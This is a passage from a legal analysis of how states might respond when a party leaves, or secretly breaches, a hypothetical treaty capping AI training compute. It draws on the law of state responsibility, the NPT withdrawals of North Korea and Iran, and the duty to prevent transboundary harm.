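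The disabling state must still actually be seeking reparation. Mexico's defense in Archer Daniels Midland failed because Mexico lacked such a purpose. A party that shuts down chips after an exit will face similar doubts, since it probably cares more about the leaving state's next training run than about the last one. If it announces that it will unlock the chips once the leaving state returns to the cap, it comes close to admitting that the old breach is a pretext. It needs to demand something that the leaving state owes.

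### Deleting the model

The most natural demand is that the leaving state delete the model. Restitution under Article 35 would restore the situation before June 1, when the model did not exist. The Commission ranks restitution first among the forms of reparation. It also noted that when a state breaks a disarmament treaty, the other parties may have a strong interest in restitution even if they have no loss they can measure in money. In its example, a state claims part of Antarctica in violation of the Antarctic Treaty, and the other parties can require it to annul the claim.

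The leaving state could object that deletion is impossible. It may have copied the model to many places or published it, and its engineers cannot unlearn what the run taught them. Article 35 excuses a state from restitution that is materially impossible. But the International Law Commission wrote that legal or practical difficulties are not enough, and that a state must still restore whatever it can. A state that has published its model could still delete its own copies, though by then this would achieve very little.

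A better objection is that deletion would give the other parties more than the treaty did. If the leaving state had obeyed the cap, it would have had no such model during the notice period, but it could have trained an identical one the day after leaving. On this argument, the other parties lost only a delay, because they had no right to prevent the model from being trained after the exit. The Commission's remarks on the Rainbow Warrior support the leaving state. Sending the agents back to Hao would have been useless to New Zealand once France no longer had to keep them there, and in general a return to the earlier situation "may be of little or no value" once the obligation has ended.

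The other parties have a fairly good answer. The Commission deliberately defined restitution narrowly, as restoring the situation before the breach, so that nobody has to work out what would have happened without it. Deleting the model also differs from returning the agents, because New Zealand was asking France to resume an undertaking that had expired, whereas deletion removes the product of a breach and leaves the state free to train again. No tribunal has considered the point, but deletion looks like the other parties' best claim.

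Article 35 also excuses restitution when the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Deletion would be a relatively light burden for the leaving state, because it could lawfully repeat the secret run in 12 days. Where the balance is unclear, the Commission prefers the injured state's position.

The balance changes if the leaving state has built on the illegal model. Suppose it trains the model for another 36 days after leaving the treaty, using all 100,000 chips. That adds 3.6 million chip-days of lawful training to the 1.2 million of the secret run, so a quarter of the total is unlawful. The other parties could argue that nobody can separate the lawful training from the unlawful, and that a state is normally responsible for the whole injury unless some of it clearly has another cause. But a tribunal may well think it disproportionate to destroy a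 model when most of its training was lawful. It might require the state to delete only the version that existed when the secret run ended.

### Compensation

Compensation under Article 36 covers damage that can be assessed in money, including lost profits if the claimant proves them. The other parties in variant 2 may have trouble identifying such damage. A government could argue that the secret run gave the leaving state's companies an unfair lead over its own, but it would have to prove that the run caused particular losses, and tribunals reject damage that is too remote or speculative.

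A claim for the costs of responding to the breach is a little more likely to succeed. A state can recover what it reasonably spent to repair or limit the damage, which might include an emergency program to protect its computer networks against the new model. It probably cannot recover the ordinary salaries of the officials who investigated. When Guinea unlawfully arrested the tanker Saiga, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded about $2.1 million to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the ship was registered. The tribunal refused to add the cost of officials' time, because dealing with such an arrest is part of a flag state's normal functions.

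The other parties also cannot claim what the leaving state gained. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the secret run used about $86 million of computing power. But compensation under Article 36 is based on the victim's loss, not the wrongdoer's benefit, and the Commission excluded punitive damages. Compensation may therefore be very small unless the model has been used in something like a cyberattack that caused separate damage.

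### Acknowledgement

If restitution and compensation do not repair the whole injury, the leaving state owes satisfaction, as long as the demand is not humiliating or out of proportion. Satisfaction in the form of an acknowledgement that it broke the treaty suits variant 2 well, because a secret violation of an arms control treaty injures the other parties' trust even when it costs them no money.

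The other parties might find an honest account of the training run more useful. The Commission mentions an inquiry into the causes of an accident as one possible form of satisfaction. By analogy, the other parties could ask the leaving state to investigate who ordered the run and to report what the model can do. The Commission also accepts that assurances against repetition can sometimes serve as satisfaction, but it would be odd if the other parties could use this to obtain a promise to stay under a cap that no longer binds the leaving state.

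Satisfaction is a weak basis for a shutdown. According to *Countermeasures*, it is highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures solely to obtain satisfaction once the other state has ended its wrongful act and offered compensation. The Commission did not discuss a state that owes no compensation because nobody can show a loss. Even so, locking a country's data centers to obtain an apology would be hard to defend as proportionate. If the withdrawing state deletes the model and pays whatever it owes, there is little case left for a shutdown.

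### Losing the claim

Under Article 45, another party can no longer invoke responsibility if it has validly waived the claim or if its conduct shows that it has accepted that the claim has lapsed.

A waiver must be clear. In the Nauru case, Australia argued that Nauru's leaders had given up their claim in an agreement on the phosphate industry and in statements around independence. The Court found no unequivocal waiver in either. A waiver can also be invalid if it rests on a serious mistake of fact, for instance because the responsible state misrepresented what it had done. If the other parties to the AI treaty sign a friendly declaration on exit day that the leaving state has met all its obligations, they have probably not waived a claim about a run that the state was hiding from them.

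Governments that know about the breach need to be more careful. Russia repeatedly demanded that Turkey repay a sum of money, without mentioning interest or damages for delay. After Turkey paid, a tribunal held that Russia had abandoned the rest of its claim. A party that asks the leaving state only to acknowledge the breach, and receives that acknowledgement, may find it difficult to demand deletion later.

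Delay alone rarely defeats a claim. International law sets no general time limit, and tribunals mostly ask whether the delay has harmed the other state, for example because it could reasonably think the matter was over. In the Tagliaferro case, an umpire accepted a claim 31 years after the injury because the claimant had given notice immediately. The parties to an AI treaty would have practical reasons to move much faster, because within a few months the leaving state may have copied the model, sold access to it or trained a successor, each of which makes deletion harder to obtain.

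### Variant 2 after the exit

Suppose that in April, a month after the exit, an engineer gives another party the records of the secret run. By then the leaving state is lawfully training on all 100,000 chips, as in variant 1, but the other party can now name a wrongful act, the 60 days of training in June and July. It can demand that the leaving state delete the model, acknowledge the breach and pay for any loss the other party can prove. If the leaving state refuses, Article 22 could excuse a shutdown, subject to the remaining conditions. Proportionality limits how many chips the other party may lock, and the secret run used only 20,000.

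The records have to be good, because the other party must prove the breach, which Mexico could not do in Corn Products. The exit may well have ended any treaty inspections, so the other party could find it hard to confirm what the engineer says. It will also struggle to confirm that the leaving state has deleted the model, since a hidden copy takes up very little space.

The leaving state can easily escape countermeasures by admitting the breach, deleting the model, paying what it owes and then demanding that the other party unlock its chips. Twelve days later, it could have lawfully trained the same model again.

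## The view that an exit can itself be defective or wrongful

The strict view and the argument from earlier breaches both assume that the state has left the treaty. That assumption is open to doubt in variant 3, where the state skips its 12 months' notice. The other parties can argue that the state is still a party, and that its training above the cap breaches the treaty every day it continues.

If they are right, they gain a right to demand that the training stop, which they could not get in variant 2. But someone has to decide whether the exit was valid, and arms control treaties rarely specify who.

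### From a failed exit to a continuing breach

Under Article 42(2) of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw from a treaty only by applying the treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention. A declaration that does not meet the treaty's exit clause is therefore ineffective unless the Convention supplies another ground. If the withdrawal is ineffective, Article 70 does not release the state from further performance. The treaty's cap on training still binds the state, so training above it is a continuing breach, and an injured state can use countermeasures to press for cessation.

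In a weaker version of the argument, the exit takes effect but the state has broken a promise about how it would leave. The cap then no longer binds the state, and the other parties can claim only reparation for the broken promise. Much of the legal dispute is about which version fits a particular defect.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case is the best support for this view. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. The treaty had no exit clause. Hungarians increasingly opposed the project on environmental grounds, and in May 1989 their government suspended work at Nagymaros, which it later abandoned. Czechoslovakia responded by planning a substitute that would divert the river on its own territory. On May 19, 1992, Hungary gave notice that it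 would terminate the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October, and Slovakia inherited the dispute when it became independent in 1993.

Hungary offered five grounds for termination: ecological necessity, impossibility of performance, a fundamental change of circumstances, Czechoslovakia's own breach, and new rules of environmental law. The International Court of Justice rejected all of them in September 1997. Necessity can excuse a state from performing a treaty for a time, but it does not end the treaty. The end of communism had not radically transformed the two countries' remaining obligations. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only after Hungary gave notice, when it diverted the river. The Court held by 11 votes to 4 that Hungary's notice had not terminated the treaty, and by 14 to 1 that Hungary had no right to suspend and abandon the works.

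The Court then considered whether the diversion was a lawful countermeasure. It accepted that Hungary had committed a wrongful act to which Czechoslovakia could respond, although the diversion came five months after Hungary claimed to have left the treaty. The defense failed because the diversion was disproportionate. A state that mistakenly believes it has left a treaty can therefore still face countermeasures for breaching it.

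Variant 3 is harder in one respect. Hungary had stopped work three years before it gave notice, so its act was wrongful whether or not the notice was valid. The leaving state in variant 3 complies with the treaty until it declares that it has withdrawn, so the disabling state has no case unless it can show that the declaration was ineffective.

### The procedure for contested exits

Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention set out the procedure for handling disagreements about an exit. A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds for leaving must notify the other parties in writing, stating what it proposes to do and why. It must then normally wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it may complete its withdrawal with a formal instrument. If a party objects, the states involved must seek a solution by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they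 find none within 12 months, any party to the dispute can start conciliation through the UN secretary-general, but the conciliators' report is not binding. Only disputes about peremptory norms can go to the International Court under these articles.

The Convention's procedure probably does not apply in full to a state that uses a treaty's own exit clause, since Article 65 covers grounds that come from the Convention. Article 67's requirement of a written instrument does apply. But if a state bypasses the exit clause and declares an immediate exit on a ground such as changed circumstances, it is relying on the Convention and has to follow its procedure. Hungary and Slovakia both accepted that Articles 65 to 67 broadly reflect customary law, and the Court drew attention to the fact that Hungary gave only six days' notice.

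Parties to an AI treaty could not count on the conciliation step, because the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention and China joined it with a reservation excluding Article 66. These articles imply, but do not state outright, that the treaty still binds a state while the others dispute its exit. They let a state go ahead without further steps only if nobody objects.

### North Korea's two notices

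North Korea is the only state that has claimed to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and asked to see other sites nearby. North Korea refused, and on March 12, 1993, it gave notice of withdrawal. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), it cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and alleged that the inspectors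 were biased. Bunn had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

On June 11, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary. A 1994 agreement with the United States then froze its plutonium program for most of a decade. In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium program. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December, and on January 10, 2003, it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993.

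This argument depends on whether a state can pause a notice of withdrawal. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give three months' notice again in 2003. Revocation seems the better reading, because otherwise a party to an AI treaty could give 12 months' notice, pause it with one day left, and then leave on one day's notice whenever it liked.

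The Security Council did very little. In 1993 China opposed any binding demand, and Resolution 825 only called on North Korea to reconsider. In 2003 China again insisted on negotiations. Bunn and Rhinelander complained in *NPT Withdrawal* that the Council did not even require North Korea to keep complying while it examined the grounds for withdrawal. After the nuclear test of 2009, the Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty at an early date. In *Going, Going, Gone?*, Evans (2021) reads the demand to return as implicitly acknowledging that North Korea had left. But the demand to retract the announcement could equally suggest that the announcement had never taken effect, so the resolution is poor evidence for either side.

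### Too little notice

Short notice is the easiest defect to prove, because any party can count the days. The parties can still disagree about its effect, and unless the treaty gives a court jurisdiction, each of them has to judge that for itself. There are three possibilities:

- The exit is void, and the state remains a party until it gives proper notice.
- The notice is valid but takes effect only when the full period has passed.
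- The exit takes effect on the date the state chose, and the state owes reparation for the missing time.

Two lawyers who studied North Korea's exit, Frederic Kirgis and Masahiko Asada, rejected the idea that short notice makes an exit void. Kirgis pointed out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. Asada likewise called the notice requirements procedural obligations, so violating them leads at most to reparation. But Joyner, who agrees with Asada, also quotes his conclusion that North Korea left on April 10, 2003, three months after the second announcement, so even Asada did not accept that one day's notice was enough.

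The second possibility seems the most sensible for an AI treaty because it preserves the right to leave and gives the other parties the time they bargained for.

### Missing reasons

Anyone can see whether a notice includes reasons, but it is less clear who can call them inadequate. When the United States gave notice in 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its statement described new missile threats but, as Evans notes, never explicitly called any of them extraordinary, and the withdrawal went ahead.

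Asada thought that an incomplete statement should not invalidate a withdrawal. He compared the duty to give the statement with the duty to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council. States often ignore the reporting duty, and he doubted that an act stops being self-defense because nobody reported it.

A 2008 judgment of the International Court supports the same conclusion. France had refused to give Djibouti a judicial file, relying on a treaty clause that allowed refusal where a state considered its essential interests at risk. The Court found that France had violated a separate duty to give reasons, but it only declared the violation and did not order France to hand over the file. By analogy, a state that leaves an AI treaty without explanation may commit a small, separate wrong and still no longer be bound by the treaty's cap. That wrong would hardly justify disabling the country's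 data centers.

A state's refusal to explain its exit may still be evidence that it doubts its own grounds for leaving. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, where it said that a state's failure to report its actions as self-defense could indicate that it did not believe its own claim.

### Events unrelated to the treaty

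Bunn and Timerbaev thought North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were plainly inadequate. The military exercises were routine and involved no nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also did not see how biased inspectors could threaten the country's supreme interests. The United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned the reasons in 1993, but this had no effect.

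Whether such objections have any legal effect depends on the words "if it decides". Joyner reads them as leaving every part of the test to the withdrawing state, because they come before the whole list of requirements. Evans agrees, and adds that the treaty sets up no body to review the decision. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The clause comes from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Britain and the United States had proposed that a conference of the parties assess the situation before a state left that treaty, but the negotiators dropped the proposal.

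Bunn and Timerbaev argue that others can judge a state's reasons for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiators of the 1968 treaty required a withdrawing state to explain its reasons and notify the Security Council, neither of which the earlier test ban treaty had required. These additions, they argue, would have little purpose if nobody could judge the reasons. During the negotiations Egypt said that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion, and many delegations seemed to agree.

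International tribunals have generally given states wide but limited discretion under clauses of this kind. In the Djibouti case the Court accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that France had to use it in good faith. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel went further in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. The trade rules let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its security during an emergency in international relations. The panel left necessity largely to Russia but decided for itself whether an emergency existed.

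In Article X, the phrase "if it decides" covers both the extraordinary events and the danger they pose, which makes review harder than it was under the trade rules. An AI treaty could instead allow withdrawal if an extraordinary event has occurred and the state considers its supreme interests at risk. With that small change, a tribunal could check whether the event had happened.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council can delay, limit or forbid a withdrawal that threatens the peace. But Evans points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the Council no authority to rule on whether a withdrawal meets Article X. The Council's powers come from the UN Charter. In a dispute over AI, the United States and China could each veto any Council action.

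### Bad faith

Even on Joyner's reading, a state must act in good faith, which he takes to mean sincerely and without pretext. A related principle, abuse of right, forbids a state from using a right for a purpose other than the one for which it exists.

A withdrawal notice is a pretext if the leaving state claims that a rival outside the AI treaty is secretly training an enormous model, but its own intelligence files show that it knows this is false. The notice is not a pretext if the state honestly believes the treaty's cap has become dangerous to it and leaves for that reason, even if it wants to start a huge training run the next day. A state does not act in bad faith merely by wanting to do what the treaty forbids, because exit clauses exist so that states can stop obeying the treaty.

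A tribunal with jurisdiction could decide whether a state was sincere. Without one, other governments would have to infer the state's motives, usually from secret evidence. Evans thinks that good faith adds only a little objectivity to Article X, though a state can persuade others more easily if it cites events that have already happened. Joyner goes further, concluding that other states and the Security Council may criticize a state's reasons but cannot overrule them. If so, other parties could condemn a bad-faith exit, but the cap would no longer bind the state that left.

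### North Korea's status in 2026

More than 23 years after North Korea's second withdrawal announcement, governments still disagree about whether it left the treaty. At the treaty's Review Conference in New York in April and May 2026, other parties did not recognize the exit as valid under Article X, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The conference papers listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, include a joint statement on the North Korean nuclear challenge endorsed by 86 parties and the European Union.

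North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, answered on May 6 that his country "is not bound by the NPT in any case", according to New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure*. He called attempts to impose the treaty's obligations on it a "wanton violation" of the treaty's spirit. He also called the withdrawal "a legitimate process", Asia Business Daily reported.

Russia now sides with North Korea, at least on whether to keep discussing North Korea's weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that when Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tried to retain a passage urging North Korea to give up its weapons at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia objected that "this issue is closed", and Iran supported Russia. The final draft did not mention North Korea. The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, mainly because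 of a dispute over Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

The American position has also been hard to follow. At the 2005 conference the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right, which Bunn and Timerbaev considered inconsistent with what it had said when negotiating the treaty. Yet the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty, according to Finke, who cites a 2025 State Department report. Parties to an AI treaty could hardly wait decades to settle whether a withdrawal was valid, because a disputed training run might be over in a few months.

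### Iran's threatened withdrawal

By late November 2026 Iran had not decided to leave the treaty, although pressure in parliament had grown since the summer. According to the Egyptian news outlet Veto, the legislator Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw on September 20. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from more senior officials. He himself thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. That would be the worst order legally, because Iran would have acquired the weapon while the treaty still forbade it.

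In mid-November another member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). On November 23 the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported in *Fars* (2026).

Iran could probably meet Article X's requirements more easily than North Korea did. Evans argued in 2021 that Iran's grounds were already more defensible than those in earlier withdrawals, and the United States and Israel have since bombed its inspected nuclear sites. These attacks clearly relate to the treaty's subject. If Iran also gave three months' notice and stated its reasons, opponents could point to few defects in its withdrawal.

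Supporters of this view might argue that a state in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot leave it, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. But Article X of the treaty contains no such bar. Germany proposed one in 2004, but the parties never adopted any. Iran would still be responsible for earlier violations after leaving, but that is separate from whether its exit is valid.

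### Variant 3 under this view

Suppose the leaving state declares on March 1 that it is withdrawing with immediate effect, and starts training on all 100,000 chips that day. How much of the training is unlawful depends on how the short notice affects the withdrawal.

| Effect of the short notice | When the cap stops binding the state | Unlawful training in the first year | What the other parties can demand |
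|---|---|---|---|
| The exit is void | 12 months after a new, proper notice | 36.5 million chip-days | An end to the training, and reparation |
| The exit is delayed | The following March 1 | 36.5 million chip-days | An end to the training until then, and reparation |
| The exit works at once | March 1 | None | Reparation for the missing notice |

If the exit is void or delayed, the unlawful training in that year comes to about 30 times the secret run in variant 2, and it is still going on when the other party locks the chips. The other party can then demand what it wants, which is that the state return to the cap. On the more likely reading, that the exit is delayed, it can make this demand for only 12 months, and after that it can claim only reparation.

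The leaving state's best reply is that its exit took effect at once, which Kirgis's reading of the notice period might allow. It would then owe something for leaving early, but the training would be lawful. This argument is respectable but fairly weak when the clause makes withdrawal take effect only after 12 months. The drafters could rule out the argument by stating that the treaty binds a departing state until the period ends, whatever date its notice gives.

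A shorter notice period would shrink this window. Finke's proposed four months would allow only about 12 million chip-days of unlawful training if the exit is delayed. Four months is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. Finke expressly leaves aside how the parties should handle a withdrawal they consider inconsistent with the treaty. He would omit the exit clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

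### The danger to the right to leave

This view could easily undermine the right to withdraw. Almost any government can find fault with a rival's reasons for leaving a treaty. If finding fault were enough to keep the rival bound, and to justify disabling its chips, a state could leave only with the consent of the parties that most wanted to stop it. Brazil raised a milder form of this worry in 1968, when it asked why a withdrawing state should have to explain itself to the Security Council.

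States have also been inconsistent. The American reasons for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Russia did not contest, were mostly about how the world had changed in 30 years. That exit might well have failed the standard that Bunn and Timerbaev apply to North Korea. They distinguish the two cases partly because the missile treaty did not require notice to the Security Council, but this has little to do with whether the reasons were good.

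Defenders of the view can answer most of these objections by limiting it to defects that anyone can verify, such as a failure to give 12 months' notice. That would exclude exits whose only flaw is an implausible reason. The disabling state also has its own interest in restraint, because it bears the risk of misjudging the exit.

Governments could also settle more of this in the treaty. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, a withdrawing state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. An AI treaty could provide that pausing a notice restarts the notice period, and give a named panel 60 days to decide whether a notice meets the exit clause. With a 12-month notice period, the parties would have the panel's decision ten months before the cap stopped binding the state.

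## The view that duties outside the treaty still bind a state that leaves

In variant 1, the other parties cannot point to a defective exit or an earlier breach, but they can still look for a wrongful act elsewhere in international law. Under Article 43 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, withdrawal from a treaty does not "in any way impair" a state's duty to fulfil an obligation that would bind it "independently of the treaty".

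Defenders of the strict view can accept Article 43, because it preserves existing duties without creating new ones. The other parties' lawyers would probably argue that the leaving state is still bound by a customary rule with the same content as the treaty's cap, and by the general duty to prevent significant harm to other states. Either duty would bind even states that never joined the treaty, so the leaving state could not escape it by withdrawing.

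### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, but Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can become binding on outside states as custom. A rule becomes custom only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. If a government keeps its AI models small only because chips are expensive, its conduct does not help establish a customary cap on model size.

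The leading case on customary rules that exist alongside a treaty is the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties. The United States argued that the Court therefore had nothing to apply, because the Charter had absorbed the older customary rules on the use of force. The Court rejected this argument and held that treaty rules and customary rules "retain a separate existence" even when their content is identical. For example, if one party breaks an essential provision of a treaty, another may be entitled to suspend the treaty, but it must still obey any rule that also exists as custom.

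The judgment also shows how much proof a customary rule needs. Although both governments agreed that the ban on force was customary law, the Court still checked what states did and why. It considered it enough that states generally followed the rule and treated departures from it as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and lawyers widely agree that the few outsiders, such as Egypt and North Korea, may not use chemical weapons either. Syria had not yet joined in August 2013, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Other governments condemned the attack as illegal, and Syria denied responsibility instead of claiming a right to use the gas. The Court looked for this pattern in its Nicaragua judgment. The Convention lets a party withdraw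 on 90 days' notice but provides that withdrawal does not affect duties under other rules of international law, particularly the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare.

The Court reached a different result on nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, it found by 11 votes to 3 that neither custom nor any treaty comprehensively banned their threat or use. No state had used one in war since 1945, but this restraint did not establish a customary ban because governments disagreed about whether it reflected a legal duty, and several powerful states relied openly on nuclear deterrence.

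A further difficulty is that a cap on AI training limits what a state may build, regardless of how the state later uses it. The customary rule on chemical weapons is clearest about their use, and it is much less settled whether custom also forbids a state outside the treaty from making or keeping them.

### What a young AI treaty could show

If 12 states had obeyed the AI treaty's cap for five years, their record would be weak evidence of custom, because they had already promised to obey. The International Court made this point in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands wanted West Germany to accept a method of dividing the North Sea continental shelf from a convention that West Germany had not ratified. More than half of the states that the two countries cited as examples were parties to the convention or soon became so. The Court presumed that these states were applying the convention, so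 it drew no conclusion about custom from their conduct.

The same judgment gives some support to the argument for a customary cap, because the Court said that custom can form in a short time if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Few countries can train the largest AI systems. If all of them observed the cap and condemned any outsider that exceeded it as a lawbreaker, a customary rule might develop fairly quickly. But the leaving state, with 100,000 chips, is probably one of these specially affected states, and its departure would count against the rule.

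The exit clause also counts against this argument, because it suggests that the parties regarded the cap as optional. It is not decisive, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an exit clause too. The number in the cap may be a greater obstacle. Customary law can include an exact figure, such as the 12-nautical-mile limit of the territorial sea, but states argued over that limit for decades. The parties to an AI treaty would probably revise their cap every few years as training methods improved, which would leave little time for any one figure to become custom.

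Current diplomacy is far from producing a customary cap. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, but a binding global regime "isn't imminent", according to UN Today, a magazine for the organization's staff. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes a narrow binding agreement on extreme cross-border risks that would cover only AI systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Such an agreement would hardly be needed if customary law already contained that limit.

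If a customary cap did develop, it might not include the treaty's inspections, dispute panel or consent to chip locks. In Nicaragua, for example, the Court held that the customary right of self-defense does not include the Charter's requirement to report to the Security Council.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The duty to prevent harm is much older. It began with a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulfur dioxide fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It required the smelter to stop causing damage.

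The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two mills on the river between them. The Court described prevention as a duty to use all available means to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify under a river treaty, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The Court declared the breach but refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill already operating.

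In July 2025, the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* applied the duty to the whole climate system. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another, such as fumes crossing a border. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but it is the fullest recent account of the duty. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court also treated the duty as one that states owe to the international community as a whole.

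### A duty of care

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence. A state must take the measures it reasonably can, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's resources. A government with 100,000 AI chips would struggle to argue that it lacked the expertise to study the risk. The duty also requires a government to regulate private companies on its territory.

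The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) divide the duty into steps. This text is separate from the Articles on State Responsibility, though the Commission adopted both in the same year. The UN General Assembly took note of it, according to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject. A state planning a hazardous activity should:

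1. Assess the possible harm to other states before authorizing the activity.
2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the technical information.
3. Wait up to six months for their reply before deciding on authorization.
4. Consult them in good faith, if any of them asks, about how to prevent the harm or reduce the risk.

If the consultations fail, the state may go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave the affected states no veto. It also wrote that a state's failure to carry out its preventive duties does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited. If a state starts an enormous training run without telling anyone, its wrongful act may therefore be failing to assess the risk or notify other states, rather than the training itself.

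This limits what the other parties can demand, because a countermeasure may enforce only the duty the state has broken. They could insist that the leaving state assess the risk, share its findings and consult, but not that it return to the treaty's cap. Article 11 of the prevention articles comes closest to letting them stop the training. A state that has received no notice can ask for an assessment if it has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm. During the consultations that follow, the state planning the activity must, if asked, take feasible measures to reduce the risk and "where appropriate" suspend the activity for a reasonable period. It is doubtful, though, whether every detail of Article 11 is already customary law.

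### The cap as a standard of care

After a state withdraws, the treaty's cap could still matter as evidence of what due diligence requires. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that current standards, including non-binding ones, help define due diligence. It considered that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests a state substantially meets its customary duties. A state outside those treaties owes the same customary duties, and if it does not cooperate in an equivalent way, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies meet those duties.

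The United States lawfully left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, after giving the required year's notice. By the Court's reasoning, it still has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the agreement it left helps to show what that duty involves.

By analogy, the parties to an AI treaty could argue that a careful government keeps training under the cap or adopts equally good safeguards. But nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties, while an AI treaty might have only a dozen parties. The Court's remark about the burden of proof also concerned only climate treaties, and a state that takes countermeasures normally has to prove the breach. The leaving state could reply that it controls the risk in other ways, such as testing its models during training and keeping them off the internet. Due diligence leaves a government considerable choice of methods,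 so exceeding the cap would rarely be enough to prove carelessness.

### No harm has yet occurred

The leaving state would first argue that its training has hurt nobody. In the climate opinion, the Court partly answered this by saying that the duty applies wherever there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has occurred.

But a duty can bind a state before the state breaches it. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The Court likewise held in 2007 that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. If that rule governs AI training, the leaving state would not breach the main duty of prevention until its model caused serious harm abroad. A shutdown before then would face the usual bar on countermeasures against a breach that has not yet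 happened.

The duty to assess avoids this problem, because a state breaks it by starting work without an assessment. The best authority is a 2015 judgment about a road that Costa Rica built along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua. The Court held that Costa Rica had violated general international law by failing to assess the environmental impact first, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. However, the Court considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, which gives little support to a government that wants to lock 100,000 chips because another state skipped an assessment.

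### Experts dispute the risk

The climate opinion rests on decades of scientific assessment, and the Court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established". There is no comparable agreement about advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that experts disagree about how likely or imminent a loss of human control is.

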